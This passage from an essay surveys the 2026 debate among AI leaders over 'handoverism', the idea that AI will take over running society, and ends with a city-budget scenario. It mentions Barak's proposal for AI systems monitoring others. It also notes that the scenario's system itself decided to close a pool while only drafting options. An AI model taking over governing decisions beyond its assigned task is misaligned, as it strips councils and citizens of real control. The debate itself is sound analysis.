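Leaders of rival companies disagreed. Castro reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". But the industry is less united than these statements suggest. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes that much of the industry quietly expects machines to take over the running of society. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard, presents his own views and not the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”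 That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this expectation because it seems inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern, but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

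Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but objects that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent machines. He discusses a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak to have trustworthy AI systems monitor the others, but it would require a limit on the pace of progress that Barak doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz sees no stable alternative except not building such machines.

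Most of this argument is about machines far more capable than the scenario's. But Amodei's line between governing and completing a task is already hard to draw in the city's budget. Forecasting tax receipts is clearly a task, and voting is governing. Drafting the three options looks like a task too, but the system decided to close the pool at that step. A company could sincerely oppose government by AI and still sell a council every part of such a system. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance or politics. If so, councils could keep voting on budgets they can't assess.
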